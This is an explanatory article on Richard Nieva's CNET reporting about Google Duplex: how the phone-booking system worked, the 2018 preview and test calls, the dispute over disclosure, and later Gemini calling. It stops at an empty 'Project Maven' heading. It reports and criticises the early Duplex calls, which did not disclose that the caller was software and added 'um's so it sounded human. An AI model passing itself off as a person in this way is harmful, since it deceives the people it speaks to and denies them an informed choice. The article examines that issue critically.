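# Richard Nieva's CNET reporting on Google's AI products and ethics disputes

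## Nieva's work at CNET and how Google Duplex worked

Richard Nieva is a technology journalist who covered Google for CNET, a consumer technology news site, in the late 2010s and around 2020. Google was then putting AI into products that affected people who had never signed up for them. In May 2018 it announced Google Duplex, a system that phones a business and holds a conversation to book a table or ask about opening hours. Nieva covered Duplex from a private preview to a live test, as well as the disputes inside Google over military work, the company's AI principles and its AI ethics team. These news reports are useful mainly as a record of what Google would tell a reporter about the risks of humanlike AI, and of how much the reporter could check.

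Nieva first wrote for Fortune, whose page of his articles, *Richard Nieva*, runs from 2012 to an oral history of Napster published in September 2013. An undated Worth profile, *Richard Nieva*, lists him as a senior reporter at CNET, covering Google and Facebook among other things. He later moved to BuzzFeed News, and Forbes announced in June 2022 that it had hired him from there. Roush (2022), in *Forbes hires four BuzzFeed tech news staffers*, reprinted the Forbes memo, which also mentions a spell at PandoDaily and credits Nieva with breaking the news that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had cut his last ties with the company. Nieva's Bluesky profile now reads "Senior Writer at Forbes covering AI". None of these profiles gives exact dates for his time at CNET.

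CBS owned CNET in 2018, which is why CBS News carried some CNET articles on its own site. One of those copies preserves CNET's first long article on Duplex. The ownership had caused trouble before. Poynter (2013) reported that CBS had forbidden CNET to give an award to a product from Dish Network, a company CBS was fighting in court, and that the reporter Greg Sandoval had quit CNET over editorial independence.

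### What Google wanted from the Assistant

Duplex was an extension of Google Assistant, the voice-operated digital helper that Google announced in 2016 at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wanted people to talk with it instead of typing queries into a search box. In *I/O*, Pichai (2016) described "an ongoing two-way dialogue between you and Google" that would follow the user from one device to the next. CNET also interviewed Pichai that year and drew on the interview when it broke the Duplex story in May 2018. CBS News' *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet* reproduces the passage, in which Pichai saw the Assistant as the essence of Google freed from the search box and told CNET to think of it as "building your own individual Google".

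Google also had a commercial reason. It had grown by answering typed questions, and Amazon's Alexa let people get answers without typing anything into Google. TechCentral described the Assistant as Pichai's attempt to catch up. CNET cited an estimate that Amazon held 69% of the American smart speaker market and Google 31%. The World Economic Forum's *Google’s AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018) described the larger aim as making technology so much a part of daily life that people would stop noticing it.

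An assistant should run errands as well as answer questions, but errands often require a phone call. Pichai said that about 60% of small American businesses had no online booking system (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Google could wait for those businesses to go online or build software that called them.

### How a call worked

On the day Google announced Duplex, Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained how it worked in *Google Duplex*. Yaniv Leviathan led the project and Yossi Matias was a Google vice president of engineering, so the account comes from the system's builders. It gives no error rates or completion figures, so it is better evidence of how Google designed the system than of how well it performed.

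A user first asked the Assistant to make a booking, either by speaking to a Google Home speaker or by typing on a phone. CNET's example was a haircut at noon on Sunday. The Assistant then asked for a range of acceptable times, such as noon to 2 p.m., because the user would not be on the line to agree to a different time. If the business took bookings through an online service like OpenTable, the Assistant used that. Otherwise, Duplex called the business from a number that was not the user's, and the user did not hear the call.

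When somebody picked up, speech recognition software turned the sound into text. The software gets more words wrong on the phone than with a smart speaker, because people talk faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine, and because of background noise and poor lines. Even a perfect transcript can be hard to interpret, since people correct themselves mid-sentence. Leviathan and Matias quote somebody reciting opening hours who starts with "Friday, Saturday, Sunday", breaks off, and begins again with Sunday separate from the other two days. The software has to work out that the second version replaces the first.

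The text then went to a recurrent neural network, which works through a sequence piece by piece and keeps a running summary of what came before. Google trained it on a collection of anonymised phone conversations, but Leviathan and Matias don't say how large the collection was or where the calls came from. The network also took in features of the audio, the history of the conversation, and details of the task, such as the service the user wanted and the time of day, and the system then produced the text of a reply. Unlike Gemini, which replaced the Assistant on most phones in September 2026, Duplex was not a large language model, meaning an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

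A speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. It controlled intonation by combining two methods, one that joins fragments of recorded speech and one that generates sound with neural networks. The system inserted "um"s and "uh"s where two very different fragments met, or where it needed more time, so that the gap would sound like a person gathering their thoughts. In Google's user studies, conversations with these hesitations sounded more familiar and natural.

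CNET's reporter, who had heard recordings but had not seen inside the system, wrote that Duplex stretched out words as though buying time, even though its responses were instantaneous. According to Leviathan and Matias, that is not quite right, because some of the hesitation covered real processing. This does not settle whether an "um" from a machine misleads the listener, since a beep would have covered the same delay.

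Duplex sometimes gave up some understanding to keep the rhythm of a human conversation. People expect an immediate answer to a simple "hello?", so at such moments it switched to faster models whose results were less certain. In extreme cases it did not wait for the recurrent network and gave a rough, usually more hesitant reply, which brought the delay under a tenth of a second. After a really complicated sentence, the engineers found that a longer pause sometimes sounded better.

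Duplex also monitored its own progress. When it detected a task it could not complete, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, it signalled a human operator, who could finish the job. Leviathan and Matias write that the system completed "the majority of its tasks" with no human involved, which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all of them. Facebook was using similar human help two years before Duplex. *Google's CEO sums up his AI vision* (2016), an unsigned repost of what appears to be CNET's Pichai interview, describes a Facebook assistant called M whose human staff stepped in when a request was too hard, and contrasts it with the "entirely machine operated" helper in Google's chat app Allo.

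The operators also trained the system. When Google took Duplex into a new kind of task, experienced operators listened to its live calls and corrected its behaviour until the calls were good enough. Leviathan and Matias call this "real-time supervised training". CNET's article uses the same phrase for rescuing a call that has gone wrong, so either Matias used it loosely in the interview or the article conflated the two ideas. The difference affects how closely people watched these calls, because an operator who is training the system follows the call as it happens, while one who takes over a failed call may have heard none of it before then.

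If the call succeeded, the Assistant texted the user a confirmation and added the appointment to the user's calendar.

### One restaurant booking

Google played CNET a 51-second recording of a call in which Duplex, using a man's voice, tries to book a table for two. An employee says good evening, Duplex answers "Hello?", and the employee says hello back. Google built the quick, low-confidence replies for exchanges like this. Duplex then asks for a table on Friday the third, with an "um" in the middle of the request.

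The employee twice asks Duplex to hold on, and each time it says "Mm hmm" and waits. Leviathan and Matias list pauses among the unspoken rules of conversation, and note that a one-second pause means something different from a two-minute one. The software has to interpret each silence correctly, or it could talk over the employee, or assume the call has ended and hang up while the employee is looking for the reservations book.

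The employee comes back, repeats the date with the month added, and asks how many people. The date is now settled, so Duplex gives only the size of the party, "For... two people." The employee repeats the number as a question and Duplex says "Yeah". Duplex relies heavily on the history of the conversation in an exchange like this one. Leviathan and Matias give the example of "Ok for 4", which in a restaurant booking can mean four o'clock or four guests. The words that show which is meant may be several sentences back, and the speech recogniser may have transcribed them wrongly.

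Google published no log of the call, so matching its lines to particular parts of the system involves some guesswork. The employee says "Friday, November third", a date that fell on a Friday in 2017 but not in 2018, so the recording was probably at least six months old when CNET heard it in May 2018. That would have given Google plenty of time to choose a good recording.

### Why Google kept Duplex to a few tasks

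Leviathan and Matias count restricting Duplex to "closed domains", subjects narrow enough for engineers to explore thoroughly, among their main research insights. Duplex could talk naturally only about subjects in which it had deep training and could not hold a general conversation. Google planned to test it in the summer of 2018 on restaurant reservations, hair appointments and questions about holiday hours.

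When Google announced its plans for the Assistant that same week, it said that people ask about even a simple subject like the weather in more than 10,000 different ways. A booking call is easier to handle because it has only a few unknowns, chiefly the day, the time and the number of people, so engineers have some hope of covering most of what an employee might say about each. Scott Huffman, Google's vice president of engineering for the Assistant, told reporters a few weeks later that the system works because it "only is able to do very narrow tasks", according to KQED's *Google's new phone assistant sounds eerily human*.

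Outsiders also doubted that systems were ready for broader conversation. SiliconANGLE quoted one commentator, Tripathy, who said the best language understanding of the day was about 70% accurate, which was too low for mainstream use. That figure depends heavily on the test used, but it gives an idea of how far general conversation seemed from a finished product in 2018.

Extending Duplex to new tasks was also laborious. Google trained a separate understanding model for each task, although the tasks shared one collection of conversations, and each new domain needed its own period with operators listening in. As Google described the system, it could not handle other kinds of calls without this work, which limited misuse. That limit helped less with the people who answered the calls, who heard a fluent, human-sounding voice and could not tell how limited the system was.

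### What survives of the coverage

Many of CNET's original pages from these years are now hard to reach. In 2023 the site deleted thousands of old articles to try to rank higher in Google's search results, as Gizmodo's *CNET Deletes Thousands of Old Articles to Game Google Search* revealed and a CNET representative confirmed. *CNET removes thousands of old articles* (Roush, 2023) relays the criteria from an internal memo, including an article's age, length and traffic. There is no evidence that Nieva's Google stories were deleted, though a five-year-old news report with few readers is the kind of page that would meet those criteria.

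The coverage therefore survives partly through copies and quotations of varying quality. The CBS News copy of the May 2018 article is long and appears complete. It gives CNET's original publication time, but according to a note, CNET added Pichai's stage remarks the next day, so this is the amended version. The copy has no byline. It is written in the first person throughout, which shows that a CNET reporter attended the briefing but not which one.

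Other outlets preserve single statements. WGLT (2018), a public radio station, credits CNET with Matias's comment that Duplex would probably tell people they were talking to a virtual assistant, which independently confirms that CNET published it. The repost of the 2016 interview is the weakest of these sources. It is on an anonymous blog, has no byline and repeats several paragraphs, but its wording of the "individual Google" remark matches CNET's own quotation from 2018. Copies like these can support what Google's executives said to CNET, but crediting a particular article to Nieva also requires a byline. Where none survives, the credit belongs to CNET.

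## What Google showed and told Nieva: the May 2018 Duplex preview

A few days before I/O opened on 8 May 2018, Google invited a CNET reporter to the Partnerplex, a building on its campus in Mountain View, California. It played two recordings of Duplex phone calls and offered interviews with two executives. CNET published its article at 10:40 a.m. Pacific time on 8 May, the day Pichai presented Duplex on stage, which suggests that Google had set an embargo. The reporter was very probably Nieva. The copy of the article on CBS News has no byline, but *Google Duplex will Disclose That it is Google Assistant Calling*, published by the voice-assistant trade site Voicebot, names him as the CNET journalist who received Google's follow-up statement that week.

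The executives were Matias, who ran Google's research centre in Tel Aviv, and Nick Fox, vice president of product and design for the Assistant and Search. Fox had spent most of his 15 years at Google on search advertising. Nieva noticed the executives watching for a reaction to the first recording, the 51-second restaurant call. In the second, two female voices, one of them Duplex's, arranged a hair appointment.

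Google declined to give a live demonstration, and CNET told its readers that "we have to take the company's word for it". That applies to nearly everything the article says about Duplex, including the basic claim that software had made the calls. The reporter could directly judge only how the voice sounded and how the executives answered questions.

The recording of the restaurant call is good evidence that Duplex's voice was convincing, but it does not show a completed booking. In CNET's transcript, the call stops once the employee has the date and the number of guests. Nobody mentions a time or a name, or confirms the table.

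CNET reported that Google said a "small" number of people would get Duplex that summer but gave no figure. Google also would not say whether it wanted to put the same voice into products like the Google Home speaker.

### The risks CNET raised

CNET first asked what would happen if the software started talking nonsense. Matias said it would not get out of control and leave small-business owners confused, and that a human would finish any call that went wrong. Because people did not normally monitor the calls, that person would have to start from scratch. Google would not say whether that person would at least have a log of the conversation.

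According to CNET, Matias called this rescue "real-time supervised training". He and Leviathan used that phrase in their technical post to mean coaching Duplex in a new kind of task. The wrong label hid Google's plan for a period of much closer supervision. CNET amended the article the next day, when the post was already public, but left the phrase in.

A briefing could not show how often Duplex would need human help. When The New York Times tried several bookings a year later, the AI made only one on its own, according to a 2019 update to The Takeout's *Google's Human-Sounding, Reservation-Making Robots Are Sometimes Just Humans* (2018).

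The second risk was that people would not know they were talking to a machine. Matias said the software would "likely" tell them when Google released the feature, although it had not done so in either recording. He added that Google believed it was "right to do this with transparency".

CNET then asked how people should treat a lifelike AI, and how a machine could reveal itself without disrupting the conversation. Fox called these "implementation questions" that Google did not "quite know all the answers to yet". The Stanford futurist Paul Saffo, the only outsider in the article, said that anyone who builds a realistic AI has an obligation to tell people they are talking to a machine. He also hoped that people would learn to recognise the "tells" of a bot.

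The last risk involved personal data. Two months earlier, news had broken that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained information on up to 87 million Facebook users without their knowledge. CNET noted that Google, too, relied on personal information to target advertising, and had made $95.4 billion from ad sales in 2017. Fox replied that Google had always given users control over their information, and that it treated questions to the Assistant exactly like search queries, with the same settings.

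His answer covered only the person who asks Assistant to book a haircut. The employee who picks up the phone has no Assistant settings to change, and CNET did not ask what Google did with recordings of the employee's voice. Voicebot reported that 12 American states require both sides to agree before anyone records a call. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex’s Chatter Is Not Quite Human* that Google needed to find out how well its system worked, but that there were "clear ethical implications" in having people talk to a machine without knowing it.

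The article also left out deliberate misuse, which academics raised with other reporters. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath warned of scam calls and automated hoaxes, according to *google ai sounds like human on phone* (2018), a blog's repost of an article from The Verge. Madeline Lamo, a graduate student at the University of Washington, told the Washington Post, in an article the NZ Herald republished, that somebody could have an assistant book 50 restaurant tables and then sell them. Google told The Verge that it was looking at safeguards against spam calls, so it might have commented on misuse to CNET too.

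### A booking call and the Turing test

CNET wrote that Duplex brought the Assistant "that much closer" to passing the Turing test, and explained that a computer passes if its responses "sound just like a human's". In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, each trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing deliberately excluded sound, so Duplex's voice, its most impressive feature, would not have helped it pass.

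The restaurant employee in CNET's recording had a table to fill and no reason to suspect or interrogate the caller. The only new information they asked for was the number of guests. According to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018), Duplex would have had no humanlike answer to a question about anything except hair or restaurants, and such a question might well have ended the call.

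In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version with students and paid online participants, who had five minutes to question both sides. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see the reaction, or tried a trick known to derail language models. Duplex could not have coped with any of this, but OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could. When told to play a shy, slangy young person, it persuaded interrogators that it was the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without those instructions.

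Speech has turned out to be a separate problem. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people talking with nine speech systems from 2025, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, about the length of CNET's clip. They then asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker in each recording was human. Listeners said yes for between 7% and 31% of the conversations, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems understood the conversation nearly as well as humans, but their regular rhythm, flat emotion and lack of "um"s and breaths revealed them as machines. Duplex was roughly the reverse, with a very good voice but the ability to handle very few kinds of conversation.

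CNET's comparison therefore describes the test incorrectly. It holds only in the loose sense that Duplex could pass for human with somebody who was not checking. But that sense is the one that matters to a person answering a restaurant's phone, and a machine can deceive that person long before it could convince a suspicious judge who was questioning it.

These experiments give mixed support to Saffo's hope that people will learn to spot the tells. In the study by Li and colleagues, the listeners most familiar with AI identified the speaker correctly 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen, however, found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often. Experience may help more with voices than with text, but it seems a weak substitute for having AI callers identify themselves.

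### The stage demonstration and its critics

A few days after CNET heard recordings of Duplex calls, Pichai played others to the I/O audience. In one, Duplex asked a hair salon for a woman's appointment at noon on 3 May. The receptionist had nothing until 1:15, so Duplex asked for something between 10 and 12, and they settled on 10. A second call, to a restaurant, did not go as expected, and Pichai praised Duplex for asking about waiting times. The developers in the audience cheered.

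Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who often criticises technology companies, found the cheering as bad as the demonstration. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes her tweet, which called it "horrifying" that the Assistant was "pretending to be human" and adding "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line. Thomas King, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told TechCrunch that the experiments appeared "designed to deceive", because they mainly tested whether people could tell the voice from a real person's. The Loop's *Duplex shows Google failing at ethical and creative AI design* (2018) reprints the remark.

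King's account of Google's aim goes further than the evidence. In the technical post, Google's engineers wrote about finishing tasks and keeping the other person comfortable, and reported no test of whether people could tell Duplex from a person. Google also had a practical reason to let employees believe they were talking to a person. The NESS (2018), a sceptics' society, pointed out that people talk differently to a computer, and Google wanted a system that could follow ordinary speech.

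But the receptionist was misled regardless of what Google intended, and Tufekci's complaint about the hesitations is hard to dismiss. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was fairly relaxed about Duplex, since a restaurant loses nothing by taking a booking from a machine. Gruber (2018) still thought it disingenuous to deny that the "um"s were meant to make people think they were talking to a human. If they only helped conversation along, he asked, why didn't the Assistant use them with its own users, who know it is software?

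### From "likely" to "disclosure built-in"

Google's position on disclosure changed several times in three days, partly because different employees gave different answers. Matias had told CNET that disclosure was "likely". In the technical post, Leviathan and Matias promised only to be clear about "the intent of the call", which a caller can do without admitting to being a machine. On stage, Pichai did not commit Google to disclosure. After the keynote, Google's representatives told The Verge that the company felt a responsibility to inform people, according to Statt's *Google now says controversial AI voice calling system will identify itself*. They also said they hoped social norms would "organically evolve" to make it clear when a caller was an AI, which sounds much more like leaving the matter to other people.

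On 9 May Scott Huffman, the Assistant's engineering chief, suggested to Bloomberg that Duplex could introduce itself as "the Google assistant" calling on behalf of a client. He opposed giving it an obviously robotic voice, because people would "probably hang up". Axios' *Google's AI is the talk of its big I/O conference* (2018) described the same commercial difficulty with disclosure, saying that people stop talking to the Assistant as they would to a human once it says it is a robot.

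The Washington Post asked Google whether Duplex would announce that it was not human, but Google's representatives did not respond. The newspaper instead quoted Matias's answer to CNET, "likely," and credited the site. It also included the views of several outside experts, which CNET's article had lacked. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wanted some form of notification, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that a bot should at least answer truthfully if asked whether it is one.

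Google issued a statement with its new position on 10 May. "We are designing this feature with disclosure built-in," a spokeswoman told Nieva, adding that the company would make sure people could identify the system. The statement described the stage calls as "an early technology demo".

The Verge and BuzzFeed News also received the statement, and the passages they printed match CNET's word for word. Many readers still heard of it through CNET, because Gizmodo and TechRadar's *Relax* both credited the site. TechRadar reprinted the statement and reassured its readers that Google seemed to have considered the ethical questions already.

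BuzzFeed News was more sceptical. For *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, Montgomery asked Google whether disclosure meant saying that an AI was calling, that it might be recording, or something else. Google declined to comment further. A spokesperson said the company did not yet know how the disclosure would sound. Asked whether the criticism had prompted Google's statement, the spokesperson referred Montgomery back to it.

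Matias had raised disclosure with CNET before the public heard any Duplex calls, so the idea came before the outcry. Later in May, Google's executives assured staff that the Duplex team had been thinking about disclosure long before I/O, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*, though a company would be expected to say that after a week of bad press. The outcry probably turned "likely" disclosure into a promise. Meyer thought this still left ethics as an afterthought, since Google could have played a call in which Duplex identified itself.

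### What the preview could establish

In the preview, two named executives answered specific questions before Google had any criticism to respond to. After 8 May, Google mostly did not respond to the same questions or gave a prepared statement. Google also admitted on the record in the preview that it did not have all the answers, which makes a company easier to press later.

The drawback of the preview was that Google chose the recordings, the interviewees and the date. CNET's article also included a lot of ordinary product news, such as six new Assistant voices and a mode that makes children say please. The reporter's warning about taking Google's word was honest, but it was not a test of the recordings.

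The article on the World Economic Forum site said Google had probably cherry-picked its calls. Gruber wrote on 11 May that playing only recordings made the whole thing feel "like a con". Axios reporters phoned more than two dozen salons and restaurants for *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018), and every one answered with the name of the business. Nobody in Pichai's two recordings named the business or asked for the customer's phone number. Axios asked Google to name the businesses and promised in writing not to identify them publicly. Google refused, and did not say whether it had edited the calls.

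CNET's recording has the same oddity. In the transcript CNET printed, the employee answers "Good evening" and gives no restaurant name. The likeliest explanation is that Google cut the name to protect the restaurant, which is very different from staging the call. One of Bloomberg's sources said Google had edited some recordings for that reason, and the news site Mashable managed to trace one of the businesses. Still, Google had told neither its audience nor, as far as the article shows, CNET that it had edited any recordings.

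Huffman conceded in June that the stage demonstration "maybe made it look a little too polished". Fox said then that Google was discussing Duplex "way earlier" than it usually does with products. Because of that timing, reporters could ask about disclosure while Google was still deciding what to do, but nobody outside the company could talk to the system by phone in May.

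## What Nieva could test: the June 2018 Duplex calls

On 26 June 2018, seven weeks after announcing Duplex, Google invited a group of reporters to Oren's Hummus Shop, a small Israeli restaurant near its Mountain View headquarters. It let them answer calls from Duplex as though they worked there. CNET published its article the next day. A mailing-list post by Farber (2018), *Google opens its human-sounding Duplex AI to public testing*, preserves the headline and some of the text, and the website Happy Ghana carries what appears to be the whole article. The repost has no byline, but the writer recalls getting "an early peek at Duplex in May" and interviewing Matias there, so this was the reporter from the preview, very probably Nieva.

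Google closely controlled the setting and did not allow video. It had held a similar event at a Thai restaurant in New York the day before. According to Fortune's *Data Sheet—Google’s Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (2018), Google bought out both restaurants for the day, and the bookings were simple, such as a table for four at 9 p.m. the following Thursday.

### Trying to derail a booking

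Nieva talked to Duplex for about three minutes and tried to trip it up. He took down the name, date and other details it gave him, then asked about sports scores. Duplex repeated that it was the Google Assistant and was trying to book a table. He asked to speak to a human, and Duplex eventually said it would put him through to an agent. After three chimes, a man at one of Google's call centres came on the line. He had logs of the call, so he confirmed the reservation and hung up.

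Nieva found the experience "both eerie and reassuring". The intonation was unsettlingly natural, but some pauses lasted slightly too long. After the caller identified itself as the Google Assistant, he began to treat it like any other robocall.

The sports question showed that Duplex would return to its task when somebody changed the subject. It was a weaker test of how Duplex handles bookings, since few restaurant employees ask callers about sports. Albert, a social scientist at Loughborough University who has compared AI and human service calls, thinks asking people to "detect" an AI in routine calls is confused, and looks instead at what the two sides do in an ordinary conversation. By that standard, the best test came from New York. In Gizmodo's *I Broke Google Duplex, But It’s Still Impressive* (2018), the reporter told Duplex that a private event would fill the restaurant from 6 to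 10. Duplex suggested 5:30. The reporter agreed, provided the party could eat and leave within 45 minutes to an hour, a condition the reporter had encountered at several real restaurants. Duplex rephrased its request a few times and gave up, and a human operator stepped in almost immediately to finish the booking.

An Associated Press reporter objected to being recorded, as a restaurant employee might well do. Duplex said it would call back on an unrecorded line. A human operator called back within minutes, took the booking and said the restaurant would get no more Duplex calls (Nakashima, 2018, *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*).

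### What Google would now say

In May, Google had promised disclosure without saying what form it would take. By June, it had a script in which Duplex would open with "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client" and add that the call was automated and would be recorded. The wording and timing varied between demonstrations. When KQED's reporter picked up, Duplex said only that it was calling to make a reservation, then identified itself as Google's automated booking service after the reporter replied.

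Google's promise about recording was weaker. During I/O, it told The Verge that Duplex would not operate in some states because of their eavesdropping laws, but it was vaguer when asked to clarify. In June, it told CNET that it would announce the recording "in states that legally require" this. CNET counted 11 states that required everyone's consent, including California, Illinois and Florida, and explained that the stricter law governs a call between two states. On calls those laws didn't cover, an employee could therefore learn that the caller was a machine without learning that Google was keeping a recording.

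The transfer also showed that the operator who spoke to Nieva had a log of the failed call. In May, Google would not say whether operators would have one. Fox confirmed that Google had edited the restaurant's name and the caller's phone number out of the stage recordings. He insisted that the calls were real, but reporters still had no evidence beyond Google's word.

They also had no independent evidence for Google's new performance figure. Fox said that full automation could handle four out of five calls, but Google did not say how many calls it had counted, which businesses it had called, or how hard the requests were. Nakashima and CNET took the figure to mean calls completed without human help, while the Washington Post, in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *Why Google's new AI assistant tells you it's a robot*, reported that Duplex booked a reservation in four out of five calls.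 These are different measures, because a call can be completed without human help and still not result in a reservation.

Even on the more favourable reading, Duplex was far from able to run without a call centre. Gizmodo estimated that 50 to 100 million American devices might be able to use it. If 50 million devices each made one call, a 99% success rate would leave 500,000 calls for people to take over, and an 80% rate would leave 10 million.

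### Why a machine that identifies itself says "um"

CNET asked Huffman why Google had made the software sound human if it did not want to deceive people. Huffman replied that people stayed on the line longer. He said that an "um" signals that the caller is still there and is a polite way to begin correcting a mistake. He had also brought a recording of an early prototype, in which a stilted British voice broke an awkward silence with "Hello". He told reporters that people hung up on the prototype, and that the success rate rose with every step towards a more natural voice.

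This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Huffman also told KQED that a human-sounding voice signals that the call is not a scam. If so, the voice helps partly because people trust the caller as they would a person, which is what the critics objected to. Google's experience also seems to come largely from calls without disclosure, since Duplex had not identified itself in any of the recordings from May. Google planned to release only a version that disclosed it was automated, and Huffman offered no evidence that the "um"s still helped after that disclosure.

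The Washington Post's reporter suggested a deliberately robotic voice, which might make people slow down and speak more clearly. Huffman said Google could either sound robotic and "expect to be treated like a robot", or disclose that the caller was a robot and fit into the way people already worked. Google had chosen the second option and would see over time whether that was the right choice.

Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, doubted that the disclosure would register with everybody. The Washington Post's call gives his doubt some support. When Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, the reporter asked "What's that?" Duplex did not pick up the question over the background noise and went on with its request. The reporter repeated the question more loudly, and Duplex answered with the date of the reservation. Duplex was set up to answer truthfully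 if asked "Are you a robot?", but an employee who missed the disclosure would have little reason to ask.

### Calls to real restaurants

Everyone who answered the phone at Oren's knew that software was calling. The reporters had no customers waiting, and the restaurant's owner, Oren Dobronsky, had agreed to host the event and expected Duplex to bring in business. So the calls could not show how often Duplex failed with ordinary employees, or what employees thought of getting such calls without being asked first. Fox acknowledged to Nakashima that some businesses had hung up on Duplex, and said the next phase was meant to find out what worked for businesses. That phase was to begin with calls asking about opening hours, made only to businesses that had opted in.

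The first outside evidence of how Duplex identified itself was misleading because the caller was human. In November 2018 VentureBeat found that two of its review phones could use Duplex, and filmed a call at Cafe Prague in San Francisco. The caller asked for a table for a client and said, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded," but didn't mention automation. The original version of The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) took this as a retreat from the June script. Both outlets later corrected their accounts. Google said that it did disclose the automation in automated calls, and that human operators only had to say they were calling from Google.

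The correction clears Google of breaking its promise but weakens VentureBeat's finding about reliability, because a person handled at least one of the successful reservations. VentureBeat had written that four in five "sounds about right", since every reservation Duplex accepted had gone through.

Google gave The New York Times better figures in May 2019 for *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). About 25% of Duplex calls started with a human caller, and a human intervened in about 15% of the calls that software started. Out of 100 calls, people began 25 and stepped into about 11 of the other 75, so about 64 were fully automated. If Fox's four in five referred to all calls, the automated share had fallen from 80% to about 64%. If he meant only calls that software began, it had risen from 80% to 85%, and the June figure had left out every call that Google gave to a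 person from the start. Nobody at the June event appears to have asked which he meant.

The newspaper's four successful bookings, three of them made by people, are too small a sample to compare with Google's percentages, and the restaurants knew about the test in advance. But the calls show how confusing the mix of human and automated callers had become. A waiter at Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California, asked a caller with an Irish accent whether he was a robot. The man laughed and said no, and Google later confirmed that he worked in a call centre. In the one fully automated booking, a restaurant manager asked whether there would be any children. Duplex replied, "I'm actually booking on behalf of a client, so I'm not too sure," which was a better answer than it gave the Washington Post a year earlier.

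Google said it used people when it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations, or when it suspected the user was a spammer. Fox added that Google was not aggressively trying to remove people from the process, because that could make the calls worse for businesses.

Employees who had not gone to a press event are the hardest group to find in the coverage. The best account of them is The Verge's *One year later, restaurants are still confused by Google Duplex* (2019). A bartender in Queens ignored three calls that showed Google on the caller ID because she thought they were spam. She answered the fourth, listened without speaking and hung up. She could not recall whether the caller had identified itself as a robot. A waitress at a Thai restaurant, who had taken a call during a lunch rush, said she would never have guessed that it came from an AI. These are only a few people, one of whom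 worked for the reporter's parents, but they worked at the kind of business Duplex was built to call, and they did not remember the disclosure. The waitress nonetheless liked the call, because English was her second language and Duplex was more patient with her than some customers were.

Businesses also had less choice than the June trial had implied, because Google was opting them in by default by the time of The Verge's article. Google later reported more than a million completed bookings in its post *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*. That total shows that Duplex was in real use, but not how many of the calls were made by people rather than the software.

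### Did Google set the standard?

Nieva mainly argued that Google's handling of Duplex would "set the tone" for how the industry treated commercial AI. Fox similarly told reporters that Google should take a stand on disclosure "so that others can follow". Google has kept to its own standard. When it brought AI calling to Search in July 2025, each call began by announcing an automated system from Google, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*. In November 2026 it built Duplex into Tasks, the part of the Gemini app that runs errands, as Matias, Leviathan and a colleague announced in Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. Businesses now hear that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line, GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) reports. They can opt out in their Google profile or during the call, according to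 Faisal's *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026).

It is harder to show that anyone followed Google's example. Disclosure bills were already before Congress and in California when Nieva tested Duplex, although Huffman and Fox said that legal considerations had not influenced them. California's law, passed later in 2018, forbids using a bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it is a poor fit for a phone call about a restaurant table. The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This is close to what Saffo had asked for in May 2018. But the European rule does not explain Google's script, because Google offers its Gemini calls only in the United States, excluding five states, as Rijo (2026)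 notes in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*.

Meta's experience suggests why a company might hesitate to copy Google. Businesses hung up when they realised they were talking to Meta's Muse AI, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Meta then tried human contractors, but ran into privacy concerns and trouble with some call centre operators. Huffman had worried about hang-ups in 2018, and they were still a problem eight years later, even though the voices had improved.

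Disclosure also matters more now that Google's calls are no longer confined to three tasks. The Gemini version works from a written description of the errand, including any alternatives the user will accept, such as a table half an hour later. It cannot give a card number over the phone. If a restaurant wants something outside the approved plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back to the user, who has to resolve the request. In a separate test on Google's Pixel 11 phones, the user can read a live transcript and take over during the call. GeekRadar notes that Google has given no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants.

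## What employees and executives said: military work and the AI ethics team

Nieva could check by phone whether Duplex identified itself, but he had no similar test for Google's military work or its treatment of its own researchers. Outsiders learned about both from leaked emails, open letters, resignations and what executives chose to say, and other outlets reported most of it first. CNET played a fairly small part. It relayed a report about resignations, summarised Google's new AI principles in its June 2018 article on Duplex, and interviewed Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, in May 2021. No byline survives for any of the three. Nieva very probably wrote the Duplex article, but nothing connects him to the other two.

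### Project Maven

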